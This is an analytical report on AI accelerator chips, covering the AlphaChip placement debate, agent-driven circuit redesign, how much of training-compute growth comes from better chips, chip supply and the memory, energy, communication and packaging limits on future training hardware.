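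*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the AlphaChip method. The researchers pre-trained it on 20 blocks from TPUs and tested it on five others. They compared its layouts with those from human experts, an academic program called RePlAce and simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. The 2021 *Nature* version reported that AlphaChip could produce layouts as good as or better than human ones in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months.

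Critics questioned whether these baselines were strong enough. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's method on other designs and found that a better version of simulated annealing often did well against it. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair:

- It left out pre-training, which is the method's main advantage. On one public design, a pre-trained model did in 6 hours about what an untrained one did in 48.
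- It used 26 processes to collect experience where Google had used 512, and half as many GPUs.
- It stopped training too early on several designs.
- It used older manufacturing processes, with different layout problems.

They also reported that in a blind test at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 of 20 blocks and lost on 4. The software's licence prevented them from publishing the full comparison. By their account, *Nature* investigated the criticism and found in the team's favour.

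Cheng and colleagues then revised their study as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used Google's own pre-trained model, 256 collection processes, twice the recommended number of training rounds and designs for a 7-nanometre process. Simulated annealing still had the best estimated score in six of nine cases, and pre-trained AlphaChip had the best in two. AlphaChip beat annealing on one timing measure in six of the nine cases. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

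The difference in computing time was much larger. For one processor design, AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours (counting each GPU as ten CPUs), simulated annealing used 896, and a commercial program from Cadence used fewer than 3. Cadence's program also produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases.

The revised study answers most of Google's objections, and it is good evidence that AlphaChip isn't generally better than strong conventional methods. It can't show how well AlphaChip does on TPU blocks, because Google hasn't released them. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, so they must have been good enough for real chips. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust them.

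It is unclear how much AlphaChip shortens the design cycle. The human experts in the revised study needed less than 12 hours per design, which suggests that macro placement need not take months. Macro placement is also only one part of physical layout, because engineers still have to place the small circuits, route the wires and check the timing. The number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25 while Google's tape-outs stayed 13 months apart. Those dates show no speed-up in the cycle, but AlphaChip may still have saved time, since Google may have chosen the interval for other reasons.

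### Agents that redesign circuits

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. It rewrote part of a TPU's matrix multiplication circuit to remove unnecessary bits, and Google adopted the change for a coming chip. The standard tools that turn Verilog into circuits also found this improvement independently, so the finished chip may have gained nothing. AlphaEvolve helped more with software, where it made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

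Amazon reported a larger circuit improvement in December 2026. According to 凤凰网, several agents worked in parallel on the power consumption of circuits for Trainium4:

1. The agents proposed changes and ran hundreds of experiments.
2. Formal methods, which prove mathematically whether two circuits behave the same, eliminated designs that gave wrong results.
3. Standard design software simulated the speed and power of the others.
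4. The agents used the results to plan the next round.

AWS says this took less than a week instead of months, and made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. It calls the gain a key reason for raising Trainium4's compute target from 6 times Trainium3's to 10 times. Even if that circuit used all the chip's power, and power were the only limit, a 30% gain would raise the target only to 7.8 times. The rest must have come from other changes, and AWS mentions dozens of improvements to the architecture.

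This task suits agents because software can check every proposal, whereas no one can test a workload forecast until the models exist. Verifying a whole chip is also harder, because engineers must first specify how every part should behave and how the parts should interact. Amazon has said that Trainium4 will be better, but not that it will arrive earlier, so it seems to have used the time saved to improve the chip.

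### The months after tape-out

The AI tools described here work on logic design, verification and physical layout. In the 32-month schedule, these take up the ten months before tape-out. If AI halved that time, the cycle would fall to 27 months, and eliminating it entirely would still leave 22 months, 14 of them after tape-out.

A wafer for an advanced chip spends roughly three to four months in the factory. It goes through more than a thousand steps, most of which can't start until the previous one has finished. The packaging company then attaches the HBM and tests the result, which adds more weeks. The first chips go through all of this before engineers can test them, and the chips for customers must go through it too. A company can start volume production before testing is complete, but it may have to throw the chips away if the engineers find a serious flaw.

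Faster design would still help with forecasting. A team that saved five months before tape-out could start five months later and deploy on the same date. At Gemini's pace, the team would see almost one more generation of models before choosing an architecture.

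## How much of the growth in training compute comes from better chips

A new chip takes two to three years to develop, while the compute behind the largest models multiplies every year. Chips can supply only part of that growth. The compute of a training run is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × duration

For the Ironwood pod in earlier examples, 9,216 chips × 2.3 petaFLOPS × 40% × 136 days gives 10^26 FLOP.

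Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit among them. If a developer uses chips that are twice as fast and buys four times as many, compute rises eightfold. The logarithm of 2 is a third of the logarithm of 8, so the faster chips get a third of the credit and the extra chips get two thirds.

### Epoch AI's split

The research group Epoch AI made this calculation for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest when they came out. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamplings of the models to estimate the uncertainty.

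| Factor | Growth per year | 80% range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Duration | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak performance per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

(The shares follow from the median growth rates and add up to 101% because of rounding.)

On this estimate, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth. Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and only the training duration for others. As a result, the growth rates of chip count, training duration and performance per chip multiply to 3.6-fold a year, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2-fold. For models with all three figures, the product is 4.3-fold.

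The table omits utilisation because Epoch AI judged the data too poor, and the effect too small, to include in the main analysis. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, in which utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year. That would account for 7% of the growth in training compute.

The results depend somewhat on which models and dates are included. Among the five largest models, the use of more chips accounts for 48% of the growth in training compute. If the analysis starts in 2017, performance per chip rises 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start includes more of the switch to GPUs with matrix units.

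### A newer growth rate and the TPU's record

Frontier training compute has grown faster than that in recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates growth of 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. The factors in the older split multiply to less than 5-fold, so at least one of them must have grown faster.

Peak performance per TPU gives another estimate of the chips' contribution. It rose 50-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood in BF16, or 100-fold if Ironwood is measured in FP8. Over eight years, that is 1.63-fold or 1.78-fold a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds a similar rate for Nvidia, with FP16 performance doubling every 1.43 years, or growing 1.62-fold a year.

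The table below divides the 5-fold growth using each of these rates, assuming that training duration still grows 1.53-fold a year. The rest is growth in the number of chips, together with any rise in utilisation.

| Performance per chip, yearly growth | Share from better chips | Share from longer runs | Share from more chips and utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times (Epoch AI's fit) | 21% | 26% | 52% |
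| 1.63 times (TPUs in BF16) | 30% | 26% | 43% |
| 1.78 times (TPUs, BF16 to FP8) | 36% | 26% | 38% |

Better chips account for between a fifth and a little over a third of the growth in training compute, and buying more chips accounts for at least as much in every estimate. The highest estimate depends on the switch from BF16 to FP8.

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and runs get 1.53 times longer each year, the computing power in use at any moment must grow about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is also 3.3-fold a year. The two estimates are consistent, but they cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck.

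This kind of accounting understates what chip designers contributed by improving the links between chips. Fast links and, later, optical switches allowed Google's largest pod to grow from 256 chips in 2017 to 8,960 in 2023. The formula counts that growth as an increase in the number of chips, although buying more chips would not have been enough to make so many work well together.

The split will also change if runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI warns that this could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, unless developers make up for it with more chips. With duration fixed and the other factors unchanged, growth would fall from 5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, and the share from better chips would rise from 30% to 41% at the TPU's BF16 rate.

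### Counting dollars

A faster chip usually costs more, so a developer with a fixed budget cares about performance per dollar. According to *Trends in AI*, the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the measured 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better performance per dollar.

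An older comparison of AI supercomputers produced a similar result. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months, so spending accounted for 9/13, or 69%, of the growth in performance.

OpenAI's electricity figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's power capacity rose 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over the same period. More efficient chips would then have contributed 1.8-fold, or a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI disclosed only the electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the conversion to computing power assumes that OpenAI's new chips match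 the mix Nvidia sold each year.

### The supply of chips

Epoch AI measures supply in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit performance by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. The counts come from company accounts, analysts and press reports. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about 6-fold in 2023, led by the H100. Leading chips become about 1.6 times faster each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the number sold must be growing at a similar rate. Better chips therefore explain about half of the growth in supply. They explain a smaller share of the growth in training compute, because a developer can also enlarge a training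 run by making it longer or by using a bigger share of the world's chips.

Broadcom's TPU deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 show how uneven the growth can be. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom delivered about 800,000 chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by 65% from the previous quarter and their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

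Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google was second. Epoch AI also publishes quarterly spending and performance per dollar for the main chips, which together give these shares of 2025 sales:

| Chips | Share of spending | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 79% | 70% |
| Google's Trillium | 5% | 13% |
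| Amazon's Trainium2 | 2% | 5% |
| All others, including other TPUs, AMD and Huawei | 14% | 12% |

Google's and Amazon's shares of spending are low partly because Epoch AI prices their chips at what the companies pay their suppliers, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips is the least certain. Huawei sold about 6% of the chips in 2025 but provided a smaller share of the computing power, because Epoch AI counts its 910C as about 0.8 of an H100, compared with 2.5 for Nvidia's GB200.

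Nvidia leads in sales, but some developers depend on it less than others. By the end of 2025, Google held more AI compute than any other company, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's TPUs.

### Do model releases follow new chips?

If new chips set the pace of releases, large models should appear at a fairly regular interval after each chip. Few developers name their hardware, but it is known for these large models:

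| Model | Released | Training chip | Chip announced | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | TPU v4 | May 2021 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A100 (press reports) | May 2020 | 34 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | TPU v4 | May 2021 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | March 2022 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800, an H100 for China | March 2023 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | TPU v5p | December 2023 | 15 |
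| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Mainly H100 and similar GPUs | March 2022 | 40 |

The gaps vary widely, from 11 to 40 months. Google used TPU v4 for both PaLM and Gemini Ultra, which it announced 20 months apart. Epoch AI's larger sample also shows chips staying in use through several generations of models. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

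The list is short and leaves out most of the newest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models, because their developers haven't named the exact chips. It also omits Huawei's Pangu models, which used too little compute to count as frontier. Announcement dates are imperfect because customers may wait a year or more to get a new chip in large numbers.

A better test is whether models improved faster when new chips arrived. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Nvidia's Blackwell chips didn't arrive in volume until early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. The faster progress therefore began with a new training method on older chips, although Blackwell may have helped sustain it.

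Google's latest models are hard to explain by a chip cycle too. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first of them on 30 September, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Four releases in five weeks can't each have followed a new chip. The models probably share much of their training, so it is more useful to ask why the whole generation was strong.

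Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and more organisational investment. But Faisal reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the quality and speed of the releases.

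The two accounts are partly compatible if AI helped with many individual tasks but had not yet sped up the whole process. Neither is direct evidence about chips, because "more compute" could mean newer TPUs, more TPUs or longer training runs.

### Better algorithms

Developers also get more from the same compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance halves about every eight months. That is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year, well above the 1.6-fold gain from faster chips. Multiplying this 2.8-fold gain by the 5-fold annual growth in actual compute gives combined growth of 14-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips contribute 13 to 22% of that growth, depending on the rate of improvement per chip.

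Prices point in the same direction. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If better hardware accounts for a 1.49-fold fall, other causes account for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7. Better algorithms explain some of that, but competition between sellers also lowers prices. The cost of training a model also need not fall as much as the price of running one.

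Algorithms and chips are hard to separate, however. FlashAttention and the Transformer succeeded partly because they used the hardware well, and researchers need chips to test new ideas. A growth rate for algorithms therefore includes some progress that would have been slower on worse hardware.

### Experiments

A developer may use most of its compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final runs or for serving users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference.

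By a rough calculation, a final training run can use a small share of the computing a developer's chips could do in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, or about 245,000 on average. At 40% utilisation in BF16, that many H100s would perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 3% of this, and one the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would use 16%.

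This weakens the link between a chip's speed and the size of the largest model, but not the link between chips and progress, because experiments run on the same kinds of chips. If performance per dollar rises by 50%, a laboratory with a fixed budget can run 50% more experiments or test ideas at a larger scale. Research won't necessarily speed up by as much, because people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

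Experiments benefit from different chip features than large training runs do. Many fit on one rack, so they gain little from a pod of 9,000 chips. They also change constantly, so researchers need hardware that runs new code without hand-tuning, and Trainium at first required it. Older chips remain useful for experiments, and OpenAI keeps them for years because it mostly rents compute on long contracts.

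### Reinforcement learning

Generating attempts took about half or more of each reinforcement learning step in the measurements described earlier. Much of that time depends on memory bandwidth, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. On TPUs, bandwidth grew 1.33-fold a year from v2 to Ironwood. On Nvidia's GPUs, memory size and bandwidth grow about 1.23-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

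Suppose generation takes 70% of a step and speeds up with TPU bandwidth, while the remaining 30% speeds up with BF16 performance. One year's improvement in chips then reduces the time for a step to:

0.7 ÷ 1.33 + 0.3 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 0.71

The step is 1.41 times faster, compared with 1.63 times for work limited only by arithmetic. By this reasoning, a shift towards reinforcement learning makes new chips less valuable.

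Measurements of complete systems suggest the opposite. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of peak performance did about 1.8 times as much of this work. Software improved during the year too, but racks such as the NVL72 also let many more GPUs share a model over fast links, which per-chip bandwidth figures don't capture. Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks also involves running agents, so the growth accounting above, which uses peak FLOPS, may understate what newer hardware contributes to this part of training.

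### The same budget on the previous generation

If a developer had the same budget but could buy only the previous generation of chips, it would lose the newer generation's gain in performance per dollar, and its training compute would be smaller by that factor. The delay is the time training compute takes to grow by the same factor. At 5-fold growth a year, the delay in years is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of 5.

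| New chip compared with older one | Gain in performance per dollar | Compute from the same budget on the older chip | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and A100, 2023 prices | 1.27 times | 79% | 2 months |
| GB200 and H100, 2025 prices | 1.76 times | 57% | 4 months |
| GB300 and H100 in FP8, 2025 prices | about 1.6 times | 64% | 3 months |
| Trillium and TPU v5p, Google's costs | about 3 times | 34% | 8 months |

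Epoch AI's own figure for the GB300 is 2.33 times the H100's. Its measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, and the figure seems to be based on the GB300's FP4 speed, which is three times its FP8 speed. In FP8, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 and costs more. Training entirely in FP4 would give a developer up to 4.7 times the H100's FP8 operations per dollar, but every FP4 recipe described earlier does some of the work in higher precision.

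The Trillium comparison probably overstates the loss for pre-training, because Google focused that chip partly on inference and its pods have only 256 chips.

For Nvidia's customers, missing one chip generation would put training compute two to four months behind, less than the usual six months between Gemini generations. The true delay would be longer, because these prices cover only the chips. Matching one GB200 in FP8 takes about two and a half H100s, which need more servers, network equipment and electricity. Chips also spend more time communicating when there are more of them. If electricity were the limit instead of money, the delay would depend on how fast energy efficiency improves, which Epoch AI puts at about 40% a year.

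Missing several generations of chips would reduce computing power much more. Across all chips sold, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At early 2023's performance per dollar, the money spent on chips in late 2025 would have bought only 40% as much computing power. If performance per dollar stopped improving and spending continued on its present path, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 23 months instead of 17.

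Spending might not stay on that path. Developers might spend more to keep up with their rivals, or investors might put in less because each dollar would buy less progress. No one has seen how the AI industry spends when chips aren't improving, so the size of either effect is unknown.

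## What limits the next training chips

Chipmakers have raised performance by fitting more arithmetic units into each package, using faster memory, supplying more power and representing numbers with fewer bits. Reducing the number of bits can probably double training speed only once more. The other methods also face limits, some physical and some set by how much factories can produce.

### Memory

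Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, Google's BF16 peak per chip grew five times as much as its HBM bandwidth. Nvidia's published figures show a smaller gap:

| GPU | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOPS) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP needed per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100, 80 GB version (2020) | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 8.0 | 313 |

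Geometry is part of the reason memory bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic capacity. Arithmetic units are spread across the whole area of a die, but the wires to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leave through its edges. Doubling the sides of a square die quadruples its area but only doubles the total length of its edges.

A company can narrow the gap by paying for better memory, as Nvidia did with Vera Rubin, where bandwidth grew faster than FP4 speed. But *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the kind of memory inside HBM, has been flat for over a decade. Each DRAM cell stores its bit in a tall, narrow capacitor that is expensive to etch. *NOVA* (2026) reports that making the cells even smaller raises their resistance and lowers their capacitance, so they become harder to read and lose their data sooner.

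Manufacturers can stack more DRAM dies instead, but *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) notes that the HBM roadmap shows no further gain in density beyond 20 dies. A current 12-die stack holds 36 GB, so a 20-die stack of the same dies would hold 60 GB. Eight such stacks would give a chip 480 GB, 1.7 times as much as TPU 8i has.

SRAM has a different problem. An SRAM cell holds its bit in two small circuits that keep each other in place, so their transistors must match closely. At today's sizes, tiny manufacturing differences upset the balance. Logic circuits tolerate such differences better because each stage restores the signal. The table combines estimates for logic from *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, with TSMC's densest SRAM cells:

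| Process | Logic area (7 nm = 1) | Cost per transistor (7 nm = 1) | SRAM cell (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| 5 nm | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.021 |
| 3 nm | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.021 |

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that SRAM cells did not shrink in N3E, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. At 2 nanometres, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a cell area of 0.0175 µm², but Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* gives 0.021 µm², the same as in N3E. The second figure is more likely to be correct because it comes from TSMC's conference presentation, which credited a 10% rise in density to smaller supporting circuits around the cells.

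At that density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, a Cerebras-sized wafer containing only SRAM would hold about 220 GB. The training state of a trillion-parameter model would still fill 73 such wafers.

### Area

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern through a mask, and the largest area it can print at once is 26 × 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's V100 covered 815 square millimetres in 2017, so the company has had almost no room to enlarge a single die since then. The newest machines print finer details but can print only half that area at once.

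Nvidia and Google get around the limit on die size by putting two compute dies in one package. TSMC's CoWoS process (chip on wafer on substrate) places the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a layer with very fine wiring. This layer can be several times larger than the largest die that can be printed. Software then has to handle a connection between the dies that is slower than the connections within each die, as it does on Google's Ironwood and Huawei's 910C.

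Smaller dies also waste less silicon. With an average of one flaw per 1,000 square millimetres, about 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies would have no flaw, compared with 67% of dies half that size. Chipmakers can still use many of the flawed dies because they build in spare circuits. Jouppi and colleagues say that Ironwood's matrix unit has a redundant row for this purpose.

Larger packages have limits of their own. Their materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, which bends the package and strains its connections. Every extra die also needs power and cooling.

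### Energy

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, modelled an 800-square-millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process. With unlimited power, it would do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45-nanometre chip. Under an 800-watt limit, it would do only about 300 times as much, because most of its transistors could not run at the same time.

Much of a chip's power goes to moving data, and the cost depends on how closely the parts are joined. Dayo and colleagues compare four kinds of connection:

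| Connection | Energy per bit (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Wires within one die, as for SRAM | 5 |
| Hybrid bonding, which joins two dies face to face | about 600 |
| Microbumps, as for HBM | about 2,000 |
| Solder bumps and a circuit board, as for ordinary DRAM | about 10,000 |

Reading Ironwood's HBM at full speed takes about 117 watts at 2,000 femtojoules per bit, or about a fifth of the chip's estimated 600 watts. Reading memory at 24.5 TB per second, Amazon's current target for Trainium4, would take about 390 watts at the same energy per bit. Fetching one 16-bit weight uses as much energy as about 120 BF16 operations on Ironwood, counting the whole chip's power, so a chip must use each weight many times per fetch to be efficient.

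Chipmakers have also let their chips draw more power. Nvidia rated the V100 at 300 watts, the H100 at 700 and each GPU in the GB200 at up to 1,200. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs draws about 145 kilowatts. With a coolant that warms by 10 °C, removing that heat would take 12 cubic metres of air per second but only 3.5 litres of water. Google has cooled its training chips with liquid since TPU v3, and Nvidia announced a 600-kilowatt rack in 2025. Cooling is therefore a solvable engineering problem, but data centres still need enough electricity to run the chips.

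Better efficiency would help with both. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional silicon could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. At Epoch AI's figure of 40% improvement a year, chips would reach that ceiling in about 16 years. The estimate starts from the minimum energy needed to switch a transistor and charge its wires, so practical difficulties could slow progress much earlier.

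### Communication across a cluster

When individual chips stop improving, a developer can buy more of them, but a training run can't use an unlimited number. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a three-month run can become before communication between chips slows it down.

A larger model needs more training tokens, and if the batch doesn't grow fast enough, it also needs more steps. Each step must then finish sooner, so more chips have to share it and each gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. If all three dimensions of that piece halve, its arithmetic falls eightfold but its data only fourfold, so eventually the links between chips can't deliver data as fast as the chips can process it.

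Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this on H100s and looked for the point where utilisation fell below 80% of what one GPU can sustain. They found it at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models:

| Simulated hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with NVLink in groups of eight | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| The same with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
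| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

Past this point, extra GPUs still speed up the run, but each contributes less. Latency sets a harder limit. A matrix multiplication split across GPUs takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small the pieces are, because starting the calculation and exchanging the results both take time. For a model with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the limit follows in four steps:

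1. Each layer has two multiplications that must wait for earlier results in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A training step therefore takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. Those steps process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model of 430 trillion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.
4. By the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

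Above a certain size, a training run could not finish in the time available, however many GPUs it used. Developers would probably run out of money before reaching that size, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Both limits depend heavily on batch size. In the simplified calculation, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch four times as large allows a run 16 times as large. The difficulty is that larger batches eventually stop helping. A common approximation for the progress made in one step is:

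progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the maximum progress per step, and a batch four times as large achieves 80%, so the developer uses four times the compute to get 1.6 times the progress.

Better models have a larger noise scale because it takes more examples to find their remaining errors, but how quickly it grows is uncertain. The main simulation assumes that the useful batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute. A DeepSeek study found growth closer to the cube root, which would move the utilisation threshold from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that "rather optimistic". Because the range is so wide, the batch size matters far more than any likely improvement in the links.

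The clusters of 2026 are still below the lower threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's site at New Carlisle has the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the site could do about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, an eighth of the threshold for dense models. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of that threshold. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs would reach the threshold in late 2027.

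Hardware has changed since the simulation. Nvidia's groups of fast-linked GPUs have grown from 8 to 72, and all 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod have links at least as fast as the H100's. Meta had used batches of up to 16 million tokens by 2024. These changes should raise the threshold. But faster chips need faster links, and in the simulation the H100 reached its limit slightly earlier than the older A100. The simulation also has no hardware failures and divides work evenly among experts, so real runs may reach the limit sooner.

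### Packaging, memory and wafers

The supply problems of late 2026 are more immediate. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of all three and that Nvidia and Apple were taking most of the advanced capacity. Amazon's chip group had recently obtained more of the 3-nanometre supply.

TSMC has to build more CoWoS lines because reducing waste on its existing ones can't add much output. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026) put the share of good packages above 98% in May. Monthly capacity should reach about 130,000 wafers by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). New equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen reported in July in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs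 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that buyers will also pay more.

If TSMC's packaging capacity takes two years to double, it will grow about 1.4-fold a year, while the number of AI chips sold has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. Packages are also getting larger, so each wafer yields fewer. Unless buyers use other packaging companies or TSMC expands faster, growth in chip numbers will have to slow. Each larger package would hold more computing power, which would partly offset the slowdown.

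High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also scarce. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less wafer capacity for phone and computer memory.

It isn't clear that one bottleneck limits the whole industry. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, needs more wafers from TSMC, but EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* also lists optical components, circuit boards and packaging as constraints. A finished accelerator needs all of them, so more packaging won't help a company that has no dies to package. Huawei faces a different constraint because export controls deny it the best memory and manufacturing tools.

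### Testing the accelerator wall

Better design might compensate for some of these limits, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff doubted that it could for long. They argued that specialisation brings a few large gains, after which a chip improves mainly because its transistors do. They called the point where design improvements run out the "accelerator wall".

"The Accelerator Wall" (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimates how much of a chip's gain comes from better design and software. It uses datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much the chip should gain from its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power, then divides the actual gain by the modelled one to get the specialisation return.

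| Application | Total gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips, per unit of area | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Video decoding chips | up to 64 times | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 13–16 times | 1.0–1.6 times |
| Image networks on reprogrammable chips | 9–24 times | up to 6 times |

The pattern is clearest in cryptocurrency mining, where the first dedicated chips were far better than CPUs but later ones improved almost entirely through newer manufacturing. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, explains that mining repeats one fixed calculation, which leaves designers few ways to improve the circuit. Chips for image-processing neural networks gained more from better design, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off as the field matured.

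Jouppi and colleagues say TPUs have "hurdled" this wall, citing the 3,600-fold rise in pod performance. That figure alone doesn't support the claim, because it includes more chips and more power. A fair test has to remove both, along with the gain from better transistors. *Defying Moore*'s estimates imply that the same circuit uses about a third as much power at 3 or 5 nanometres as at 16. The rise then divides roughly as follows:

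| Source of the gain, TPU v2 to Ironwood | Factor | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in a pod | 36 | 44% |
| More power per chip | 3.4 | 15% |
| Better transistors | about 3 | 13% |
| FP8 instead of BF16 | 2 | 8% |
| Design and everything else | about 4.9 | 19% |

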